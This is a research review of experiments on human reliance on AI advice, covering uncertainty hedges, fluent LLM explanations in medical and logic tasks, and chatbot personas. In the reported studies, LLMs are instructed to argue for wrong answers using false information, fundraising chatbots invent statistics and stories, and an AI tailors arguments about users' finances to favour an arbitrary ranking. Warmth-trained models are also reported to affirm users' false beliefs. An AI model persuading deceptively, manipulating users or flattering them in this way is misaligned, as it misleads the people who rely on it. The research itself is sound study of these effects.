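In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions each. The 404 were left after the researchers excluded 252 of 656 responses under rules set in advance. Participants could use any source, and their answers had no bearing on their own health. The experiment was pre-registered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

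Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", and the fourth had no AI. The text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources, and was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the second group, a random half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", instead of "Yes" or "No". For the third group, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

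| Measure | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

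Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, answered more questions correctly, had less confidence in its answers and were less willing to use it. All four differences were statistically significant. Their belief that the system was trustworthy hardly changed, and they didn't find it more human-like. The impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures.

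Kim and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that first-person wording has the stronger effect. When they compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the system. Within each group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the answer it was attached to by more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

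The first-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including its answers without a hedge. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information (51.5% compared with 41.3%). People who attribute the uncertainty to the system's limitations, rather than to a hard question, have a reason to doubt its next answer too.

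### How much overreliance remained

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows their results, restated as the share of participants' answers that matched the AI's.

| Group and type of answer | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Matched the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35.3% | 77.9% |
| No hedges | 67.0% | 88.5% |
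| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 83.1% |

When the AI was wrong but hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure"), people still gave its wrong answer 48% of the time. Without AI, 35.3% of answers were wrong in the same way, so the AI added about 13 percentage points of error. It added about 17 points when it hedged impersonally and 32 when it never hedged. Hedging therefore removed roughly half of the added error or a little more. Participants would still have done better without this AI, though it was unusually inaccurate, performing no better than chance.

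### Do hedges lower reliance on right answers too?

A hedge that only makes people agree less will lead them to reject good advice along with bad. The hedges in this study largely had that effect, because the researchers had placed them at random and a hedge couldn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. The first-person hedge lowered agreement by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and by 3 when it was right, but it lowered the odds of agreement (how often people agreed, divided by how often they disagreed) by nearly the same proportion, about 29% for wrong answers and 30% for right ones. The impersonal hedge lowered the odds by 47% for wrong answers and 73% for right ones.

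Accuracy could still rise because participants could check the AI's answers. They reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. People who check a right answer will usually end up accepting it. The experiment also had an unusually high share of wrong AI answers, which gave the hedges more chances to prevent mistakes. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, the impersonal hedge would have reduced participants' correct answers by about six per hundred, and the first-person hedge would have made almost no difference.

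Suppose a lender's LLM makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right, so a loan officer who follows them all gets 80 right. Now suppose the LLM hedges 30 of them, and the officer follows the other 70 but decides the hedged cases alone, with 60% accuracy. If the hedges fall at random, 24 of those 30 recommendations were right and the officer gets only 18 right, so the total drops to 74. If the hedged recommendations instead include 15 of the 20 wrong ones, the officer still gets 18 of the 30 right, but the LLM would have got only 15, so the total rises to 83.

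| What the officer does with the 30 hedged cases | Hedges at random | Hedges on 15 of the 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the LLM anyway | 80 | 80 |
| Uses own judgement (60% right) | 74 | 83 |
| Checks the payslips (90% right) | 83 | 92 |

A hedge helps when the person is more likely than the LLM to be right about the hedged cases. This is easier to achieve when the LLM hedges the answers it is most likely to get wrong, and when the person has a way to check them. The example assumes that the officer is equally accurate on all cases, which is optimistic, because cases that are hard for the LLM may well be hard for the officer too.

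Signs of doubt also don't always lead people to check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues at different levels of an LLM's response. Cues on individual tokens increased agreement with the AI. Cues on the output as a whole didn't increase agreement, but lowered people's confidence in their own answers. A third type, attached to what the paper calls relations, also made people less likely to search the internet or open the links provided. They seem to have used the cues instead of checking.

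### Is medium uncertainty best?

Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a simulated LLM that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. The medium-uncertainty advice was plain text, while the other two versions added "I'm sure that" or "It could be". The plain advice led to the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not it was accurate, so the result supports leaving such phrases out rather than hedging moderately.

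The lower trust fits what Kim and colleagues found about people's willingness to use a system that keeps saying "I'm not sure". The lower performance seems to conflict with the gain in accuracy they found, but a difference between the tasks may explain this. Someone who doubts a medical answer can search for a better one, while a Codenames player who doubts the advice can do little except make another guess.

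## How fluent explanations and conversation hide errors

LLMs usually answer in clear, well-organised prose, with an occasional hedge. Psychologists call a text fluent when people find it easy to read and understand, and they have found that people tend to judge fluent statements to be truer.

### Why easy reading passes for truth

The research began with a 1977 study of repetition by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino. In three sessions, two weeks apart, college students rated the truth of 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sport and the arts. Some of the statements appeared in every session. Ratings of these repeated statements rose whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others didn't change. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

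In an experiment published in 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied only how legible statements were, because repeating a statement also makes it familiar. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often.

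Outside the laboratory, fluency can be a reasonable guide to accuracy, because someone who knows a subject usually explains it better than someone who is guessing. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, cite research by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which explanations helped accurate information spread between people, mainly because people explained correct answers more richly. Khanna and colleagues argue that this advantage disappears with AI, whose explanations are about equally rich for right and wrong diagnoses. A colleague who half-remembers an income rule may hesitate or contradict herself, but an LLM that has the rule wrong can write as smoothly as one that has it right. When that happens, readers can't use fluency to tell which answer is correct.

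The early experiments used single statements, so they only suggest how a page of AI advice might affect readers. Experiments with LLM explanations don't isolate the effect of fluency, because an explanation gives readers reasons as well as smooth prose. But they can show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Medical students and explained diagnoses

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, which was right in 73.4% of cases, and could divide the points again. About half the students saw only the advice, and the others also saw clinical reasons for it, such as symptoms and test results. Students earned more by putting more points on the correct diagnosis, and accurate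 answers also increased a donation to patients.

| AI advice | Points on the correct diagnosis, no explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4 | 93.7 | +6.3 |
| Wrong | 14.3 | 9.4 | −4.9 |

Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised the overall average by about 3 points. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper is a draft and reports them inconsistently. The differences above come from its table, but its text gives +6.0 and −4.4, and its abstract gives +4.3 and −4.6.

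The effects were larger than average among students whose first answer differed from the AI's. Students who started with the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice had put 79.9 points on the correct answer. They ended with 35.7 points on it if the advice came without an explanation and 21.3 if it came with one. The advice alone therefore caused most of the drop, 44.2 points, and the explanation added another 14.4. Students who started with a wrong diagnosis and saw right advice ended with 74.6 points on the correct answer without an explanation and 88.4 with one, a gain of 13.8 points that is almost as large as the loss from explanations of wrong advice.

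Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose the AI is right with probability μ and its errors fall evenly on the other four diagnoses. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave a diagnosis probability p before the AI recommended it should then give it a probability of

p × μ / (p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) / 4)

If a student thinks diagnosis B has a 5% chance and an AI with 73% accuracy recommends it, B's probability should rise to about 36%. A student who raises it to 60% is treating the AI as if it were about 88% accurate.

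Applied to the students' actual answers, this method gives the following averages:

| AI advice | Implied AI accuracy, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Even without explanations, students gave correct advice more weight than wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Explanations increased the weight of both by a similar amount. They also made students more certain when the AI was wrong (0.886, compared with 0.840 without explanations). The certainty scale runs from 0.2, when students spread their points evenly over the five diagnoses, to 1, when they put all their points on one.

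Some students received the advice as probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities kept 18.2 points on the correct diagnosis, compared with 10.4 for those who saw a single recommendation. Explanations lowered these figures to 11.6 and 7.3. The drop was larger with probabilities, but this difference could be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a plausible story makes people overlook the uncertainty in the probabilities.

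The draft also says that explanations of wrong advice hurt uncertain students most, but its figures don't show this. The least certain quarter of students lost 3.7 points and the most certain quarter lost 3.0, while the middle two quarters lost 5.3 and 7.8.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin images

The medical-student experiment compared a group that saw reasons with one that saw none, so any kind of explanation might have had the same effect. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM text with two visual explanations. In the study, 623 people without medical backgrounds were asked to classify 12 skin images as melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten. Everyone saw its diagnosis and a confidence figure, and each group also saw one of the following: a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images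 with the same diagnosis, an LLM's written explanation, or nothing more.

The table shows how accuracy changed with AI help, in percentage points:

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. LLM text had the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, LLM text would beat no explanation only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

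The researchers gave the LLM the AI's diagnosis to explain, so it produced reasons for melanoma whenever that was the diagnosis. In one case the AI misclassified a harmless but unusual mole, and the LLM wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader can see in the picture that the halves differ and take this as confirmation of the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the LLM rarely invented features but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. They suggest that naming a feature can also change how people perceive an unclear image.

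LLM explanations that dermatologists rated as low quality were no less persuasive than those they rated higher. When the AI was right, the advantage of LLM text over visual explanations was clearest among low-quality explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT IMES's account of the study, adds that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

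Xu and colleagues later published the study in *Nature Medicine*. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a news summary of that version, reports that LLM explanations frequently increased lay people's confidence in wrong answers. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues made the narrower claim that LLM text weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

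Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who looked at an image and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong AI advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that medical training protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, which left few right answers for wrong advice to change. The lay people started at about 70% on their easier task. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

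A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of the students gave correct answers only when the AI was right, which Xu and colleagues interpret as deference to the AI. But this measure also counts people who reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and can't name the right one.

The LLM text improved the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with LLM text and 0.08 without AI, so they had a better idea of when they might be wrong. This benefit held even when the AI was wrong.

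Among physicians given LLM text, the share who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice before giving any answer of their own. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people.

### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI's answer before its explanation to separate the effects of the two. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel, and paid them for correct answers. Participants solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, which was LLM text for some puzzles and a heat map for others. They could change their answer at each stage and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

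| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they saw the explanation, a statistically significant increase, though their accuracy didn't improve further. These figures combine LLM text and heat maps, so they don't isolate the effect of fluent prose. Nobody looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so people may also have become more confident because they had longer to think.

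### Conversation and feedback

A user who doubts a written explanation can only reread it or look elsewhere, but in a conversation they can ask questions and raise objections. This could expose a weak argument or give the LLM more chances to persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of conversation and of learning the right answer afterwards.

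In their third experiment, 420 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then got advice on five questions they had felt sure about. Some chatted for up to five minutes per question with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and permission to use false information. Others saw only a one-line hint that stated an answer.

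On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question, and the rest got no feedback. On the fifth, the assistant argued for a wrong answer in every group, against a correct answer that students held with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how often they switched to the wrong answer:

| Type of advice | Feedback | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
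|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of the students who talked to it, and the one that had been right four times persuaded 38%, but this difference could be due to chance. With feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected how often it persuaded students.

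Feedback protected students from the consistently wrong assistant, but it didn't teach them to recognise a wrong argument. Two thirds of the students who had seen the other assistant answer four questions correctly followed it when it was wrong, even though they had been almost certain of the correct answer. By Guo and colleagues' standard, following an adviser with a perfect record may be a sensible policy, but it still leaves people exposed to a good system's occasional errors.

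Across all these groups, conversation persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. The assistant's record had about the same effect on persuasion in both formats, with no significant difference. So conversation seems to have made advice more persuasive without making students much better at using the record.

An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues ended with a question that students felt unsure about. Without feedback, about 90% followed the assistant, whether its earlier answers had been all right, half right or all wrong. When the students later rated how often it had made incorrect statements, they gave the always-wrong and half-right assistants the same score. In a version with feedback, 61% still followed an assistant that they had just seen give four wrong answers. Reliance generally started high and fell only when students learned of errors, rather than growing as the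 assistant gave correct answers.

In practice, people rarely get such clear and immediate feedback. A loan officer may learn only after months or years that a borrower has defaulted, and the cause may be a lost job rather than bad advice. If the officer refuses a loan, they may never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

The students had little at stake, and the questions were puzzles rather than cases with records to consult. Ordinary assistants also aren't instructed to defend wrong answers. The experiments show how persuasive an LLM can be when it is wrong, but not how often one would mislead a professional.

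In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues had GPT-5 and human advisers argue for assigned answers. Participants recruited online ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, respectively.

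Human advisers did worst (26%) when they defended false answers they had initially rejected. This fits the idea that people's arguments get noticeably weaker when they are wrong, while an LLM's arguments remain convincing. But the gap between true and false claims was not significantly larger for humans than for the LLM, so the comparison is only suggestive. The LLM's messages were also about four times as long as the humans'.

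### When an explanation exposes an error

LLM explanations don't always make people worse at catching mistakes. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people, split into groups of 20, ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six of them.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
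| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People with LLM explanations corrected more of the AI's wrong answers, so the explanations didn't just make the advice more persuasive. This group was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%, but they still missed more than half of its errors. In a similar experiment with the visual puzzles, people with LLM explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI advice, although the differences between groups weren't quite statistically significant.

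On the law-school questions, people corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers with LLM explanations and 22 of 80 without. The size of this benefit is uncertain because it comes from few decisions and because the paper reports identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

One plausible reason is that a law-school question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. The reader can go back to the passage and see whether the explanation's conclusion follows from it. A layperson looking at a mole can see that it is uneven but usually doesn't know how often harmless moles look like that. To find an error, a reader needs the facts the explanation relies on and enough knowledge to judge whether those facts support the conclusion.

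For example, an LLM's answer to a caseworker might be that a claimant qualifies because her income of £1,450 a month is below the limit of £1,500. A caseworker who knows that the limit is now £1,400 can see that the advice is wrong. If the answer is only that "her income is comfortably within the permitted range", it reads just as well but doesn't show the outdated limit. A caseworker who doesn't know the current limit may miss the error either way.

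Jones and colleagues' results also suggest that prior knowledge matters. In the third experiment, students without feedback were sure of their answers to the first four questions. When the assistant disagreed with them in conversation, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. One-line hints were no more persuasive when right (25%) than when wrong (32%), so students must have picked up something from the arguments. Students felt unsure about the final question, and there the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right. In the first experiment, it won 76% of arguments over that question when it was right and 82% when it was wrong.

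Explanations can also help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions. Performance improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors.

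People who know enough to spot an error don't always use that knowledge. In experiments that Lisa Fazio and colleagues published in 2015, repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who knew the correct facts. Among Khanna and colleagues' medical students, the quarter with the most accurate first answers lost 10.0 points when wrong advice came with an explanation, while the least accurate quarter lost 2.6. The better students could lose more points because more of their first answers were right, but their knowledge didn't prevent the explanations from misleading them.

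## How personas change trust and decisions

People who can't judge an explanation on its merits may judge its source instead. This is often sensible with a human adviser, because a job title usually reflects training and a confident manner sometimes reflects experience. But developers choose an AI system's persona and can change it without improving the system's knowledge.

A persona has several parts, which could affect people for different reasons. Take "Clara", the benefits office's assistant:

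| Part of the persona | Example | Why it might increase reliance |
|---|---|---|
| First-person language | "I've looked through this claim" | Suggests that someone has thought about the case |
| Name or avatar | "Clara", with a portrait | Makes the system seem more like a person |
| Warmth | "Great question!" | Suggests good intentions |
| Personality | Cheerful, blunt or gloomy throughout | Makes the adviser seem likeable or forceful |
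| Claimed expertise | "Senior eligibility adviser" | Suggests competence |
| Tailoring to the user | "As a former nurse, you'll know that..." | Makes the advice feel familiar and relevant |

Researchers often explain these effects with the stereotype content model, a social psychology theory that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they are capable). Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a cue makes the system seem warmer or more competent, which leads people to trust it more and therefore follow its advice more readily. Tailoring could raise trust partly by making a chatbot seem warmer, since users who think a chatbot is personalised also tend to find it warm.

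A friendlier Clara could be either more or less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, cite a finding that smiling emoticons in formal messages make the sender seem less competent but no warmer. They also cite research in which people who wanted to be accurate were swayed more by cold but competent sources than by warm but incompetent ones.

### Warmth and tailoring in a budget decision

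Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to approve or reject a public budget for a fictional city that faced flooding. Experts had assessed a proposed flood barrier and recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants made their decision and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

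The researchers wrote the counterarguments in advance and gave everybody the same ones, varying only the presentation. Warm assistants opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. Tailored assistants mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies from that field. One group got both warmth and tailoring, and another got neither.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was about 4 points less persuasive than the neutral one, but this difference could be due to chance.

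The two 7-point effects are tentative. Both only just reached statistical significance, and the sample was too small to detect effects of that size reliably. They also lost significance when the analysis accounted for the length and readability of the answers. That result doesn't rule out the effects, because the cues themselves changed both length and readability (tailored answers were about 21 words longer, for example). The experiment better supports the weaker conclusion that neither cue made the assistant more persuasive.

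Neither cue had a detectable effect on the decision itself. In every group, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it afterward.

Yazan and colleagues interpret this as deference to an AI over experts. But the experts never replied to the assistant, and each of its answers ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. No group got the same counterarguments from a person or on a plain page, so many participants might have changed their minds after one-sided criticism from any source. Participants also had nothing personal at stake. The scenario had no right answer, so the switches show that participants were influenced, but not necessarily that they made a mistake.

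Warmth and tailoring didn't measurably change trust in the assistant either. This may be because the LLM was already fairly friendly by default, so a few emojis added little. The neutral version had an average warmth rating of 4.49 out of 7.

### Tailoring with facts that matter to the decision

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used tailoring based on facts that could matter to the decision, whereas a job or hobby has no bearing on the budget for a flood barrier. The participants were 240 Americans who had invested in shares before. Each ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and ranked them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the evidence supported more than one sensible ranking.

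The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation. In the first, the AI matched its style to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. In the second, it tied every argument to the participant's circumstances and values, such as their age, occupation, household or income. The AI used the same evidence and the same sequence of arguments with everyone. The published totals imply the following shares of people who changed their ranking, with 60 people in each group:

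| | General arguments | Arguments tied to the user's circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 27% | 55% |
| Style matched to personality | 43% | 63% |

Across both styles, arguments tied to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved their rankings closer to the AI's. The matched style raised the share from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

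Tailoring arguments to people's circumstances had no such effect on how likely participants said they were to invest. The AI's favourite stock gained about 27 points on a 100-point scale relative to its least favoured one, whether or not the arguments were tailored. Perhaps tailoring mostly changed rankings that were already close. Ranking unnamed companies is also very different from moving one's savings.

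The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in rotation, without regard to the user, so the AI could have used the same person's age and income to argue for any of the six possible orders. One retired teacher might have heard that her circumstances favoured Company A, while another with the same income heard that they favoured Company C. This kind of tailoring therefore can't be defended as good advice, even though someone near retirement has reason to avoid risky shares.

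Participants who got these arguments didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or likeable, or its ranking as more correct. But they reported that it had influenced them more (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), so they were partly aware of its effect and changed their rankings anyway. Commercial systems already have the information needed to make such arguments. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" that shape its answers.

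Evidence from politics is less consistent. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of 77,000 people in which personalisation didn't make AI more persuasive, and a smaller one in which GPT-4 with access to personal details persuaded people more often than human debaters did. Personal details may help an argument only when they give people a reason to care about it, but none of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

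### Advisers people like and advisers people follow

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbot personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The 360 participants were from the European Union and the United Kingdom, and all had given to charity before. They talked for three minutes to a GPT-4o chatbot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

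Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight chatbots (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots tended to raise slightly more than optimistic ones, with borderline significance (p = 0.05). Yet people rated the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence.

Based on the questionnaires alone, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about half a euro less per person, the opposite of what happened. Across all participants, donations were €0.97 higher for each extra point of trust and €0.92 higher for each extra point of competence. The pessimistic messages may have made people feel worse about the animals as well as about the chatbot, and so more willing to give.

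Those messages differed in substance as well as tone. Genç and colleagues instructed the pessimistic chatbots never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death, while the optimistic ones told success stories. Rational chatbots used statistics and emotional ones told personal stories, and the instructions allowed them to invent both. The experiment therefore compares eight different appeals for money and can't show the effect of changing only the tone.

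It is also weak evidence about authority. In a separate check with 193 people, only about a quarter of those who talked to an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognised it as submissive. People may not have noticed the difference, which could explain why authority had no effect on donations.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 participants in a laboratory study discussed investments with LLM advisers. They were more satisfied with an extraverted adviser and felt more emotional trust in it, even though its advice was worse. The study was small, and the adviser's personality may have affected how well it found out what clients needed as well as how it sounded. Still, a bank that chose between these advisers by customer satisfaction would have chosen the one that gave worse advice.

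An older experiment by Ruijten, which Rahman and colleagues describe, similarly showed that people liked a dominant system less but found it more persuasive. Matching the system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of it but didn't make it more persuasive.

### Human-like and agreeable wording in emergencies

In an emergency, a chatbot's friendly manner might reassure people or waste their time. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 members of a Dutch online panel a two-minute video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a fire in a building. Participants imagined themselves as the responder and rated how likely they were to send in a team, wait for help or do nothing.

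Kellij and Kerstholt tested a chatbot that used either human-like or machine-like language, and paired each style with three levels of information about its reliability. Some participants received no such information, some learned that the chatbot was about 75% correct, and others learned this and also saw the more certain parts of its answers in dark blue and the less certain parts in light blue.

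Neither factor, alone or combined with the other, significantly affected trust or the chosen action. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in all six groups. Participants who saw human-like language remembered the facts of the fire slightly less well (5.2 points versus 5.4 on the control questions). The human-like chatbot also used more words, which may have made the facts harder to pick out.

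These null results are weak evidence of no effect, because the differences between the groups were hard to notice. Participants rated the human-like chatbot only slightly more human than the machine-like one (3.09 against 2.86 out of 5). Only 51% of those shown just the 75% figure later remembered getting any information about reliability, compared with 62% of those who also saw the colours. Participants also only watched someone else's conversation, whereas a responder outside a burning building would have more reason to pay attention but less time to read.

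Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, found that wording affected how people rated a system. They showed 140 older adults illustrated stories with recorded speech. In the stories, a voice assistant called Robin gives an older man a routine reminder or an emergency warning, then explains why. Each participant heard one of four versions of Robin: high or low in agreeableness, or high or low in extraversion.

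The four versions cited the same facts. To explain a reminder about the rubbish, the agreeable Robin said it "thought a reminder now might be helpful", while the disagreeable one said "take it out now". The researchers also varied whether the evidence came from what the man had told Robin before or from sensors in his home.

Participants preferred the agreeable version of Robin whether its explanations cited current sensor readings, such as a sign of fire, or earlier conversations. In emergencies, they especially favoured explanations based on sensor readings. Sensor evidence also improved ratings more when Robin was reserved and factual than when it was talkative.

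These are ratings of a fictional assistant, not decisions, so someone who prefers "a reminder now might be helpful" might still leave the house faster after a blunt order. The preference for sensor evidence is easier to defend, because a current reading is better evidence of whether there is a fire now than a remark from last week.

### Why the results conflict

The table lists the main comparisons and separates what people said about the system from what they decided:

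| Experiment | What changed | Ratings of the system | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Praise and emojis | No detectable change in trust | No detectable change |
| Yazan and colleagues | Analogies from the user's background | No detectable change in trust | No detectable change |
| Rahman and colleagues | Style matched to personality | No detectable change | No reliable change |
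| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments tied to the user's circumstances | No detectable change, except that people felt more influenced | More people changed their ranking |
| Genç and colleagues | Pessimistic tone and content | Less trust, lower competence | Slightly higher donations, borderline |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | Human-like wording | No detectable change in trust | No detectable change |
| Mathur and colleagues | Agreeable wording | More favourable | Not measured |

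Part of the conflict arises because studies use "persona" for very different changes. Some add surface cues such as emoji, which leave the argument unchanged. Others add points about the user's circumstances, such as their income, which give the user something new to consider. In these experiments, the only clear change in decisions came from arguments about people's circumstances, and the borderline change in donations came from chatbots that told different stories. Surface cues had little effect on decisions.

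Yazan and colleagues added warmth through instructions and kept the arguments fixed, so it was only a surface cue. Developers can also train a model to be warm, and this can change its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained several LLMs to write more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions made more mistakes, including on medical questions. They were also more sycophantic, agreeing more readily with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. According to Yazan and colleagues, the study showed that training a model to use even superficial signs of warmth can have these effects.

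Training a model to be warm could also harm decisions by changing its answers, even if users trust it no more than before. Suppose a caseworker writes, "I've had an awful week, but I'm sure this claimant is over the limit." A model trained to be warm might be more likely to confirm the mistake, and the caseworker could then make a worse decision. An experiment in which every persona gave the same answers would not detect this effect.

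The rest of the conflict arises because trust is only one influence on whether people rely on an AI. Their decisions also depend on the arguments, on what they already believe and on how close the choice is. In the flood experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rated the assistant's competence lower but were more likely to follow it. In the investment experiment, people who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved the most towards it, yet rated its advice as less correct. They moved more partly because they had more room to move.

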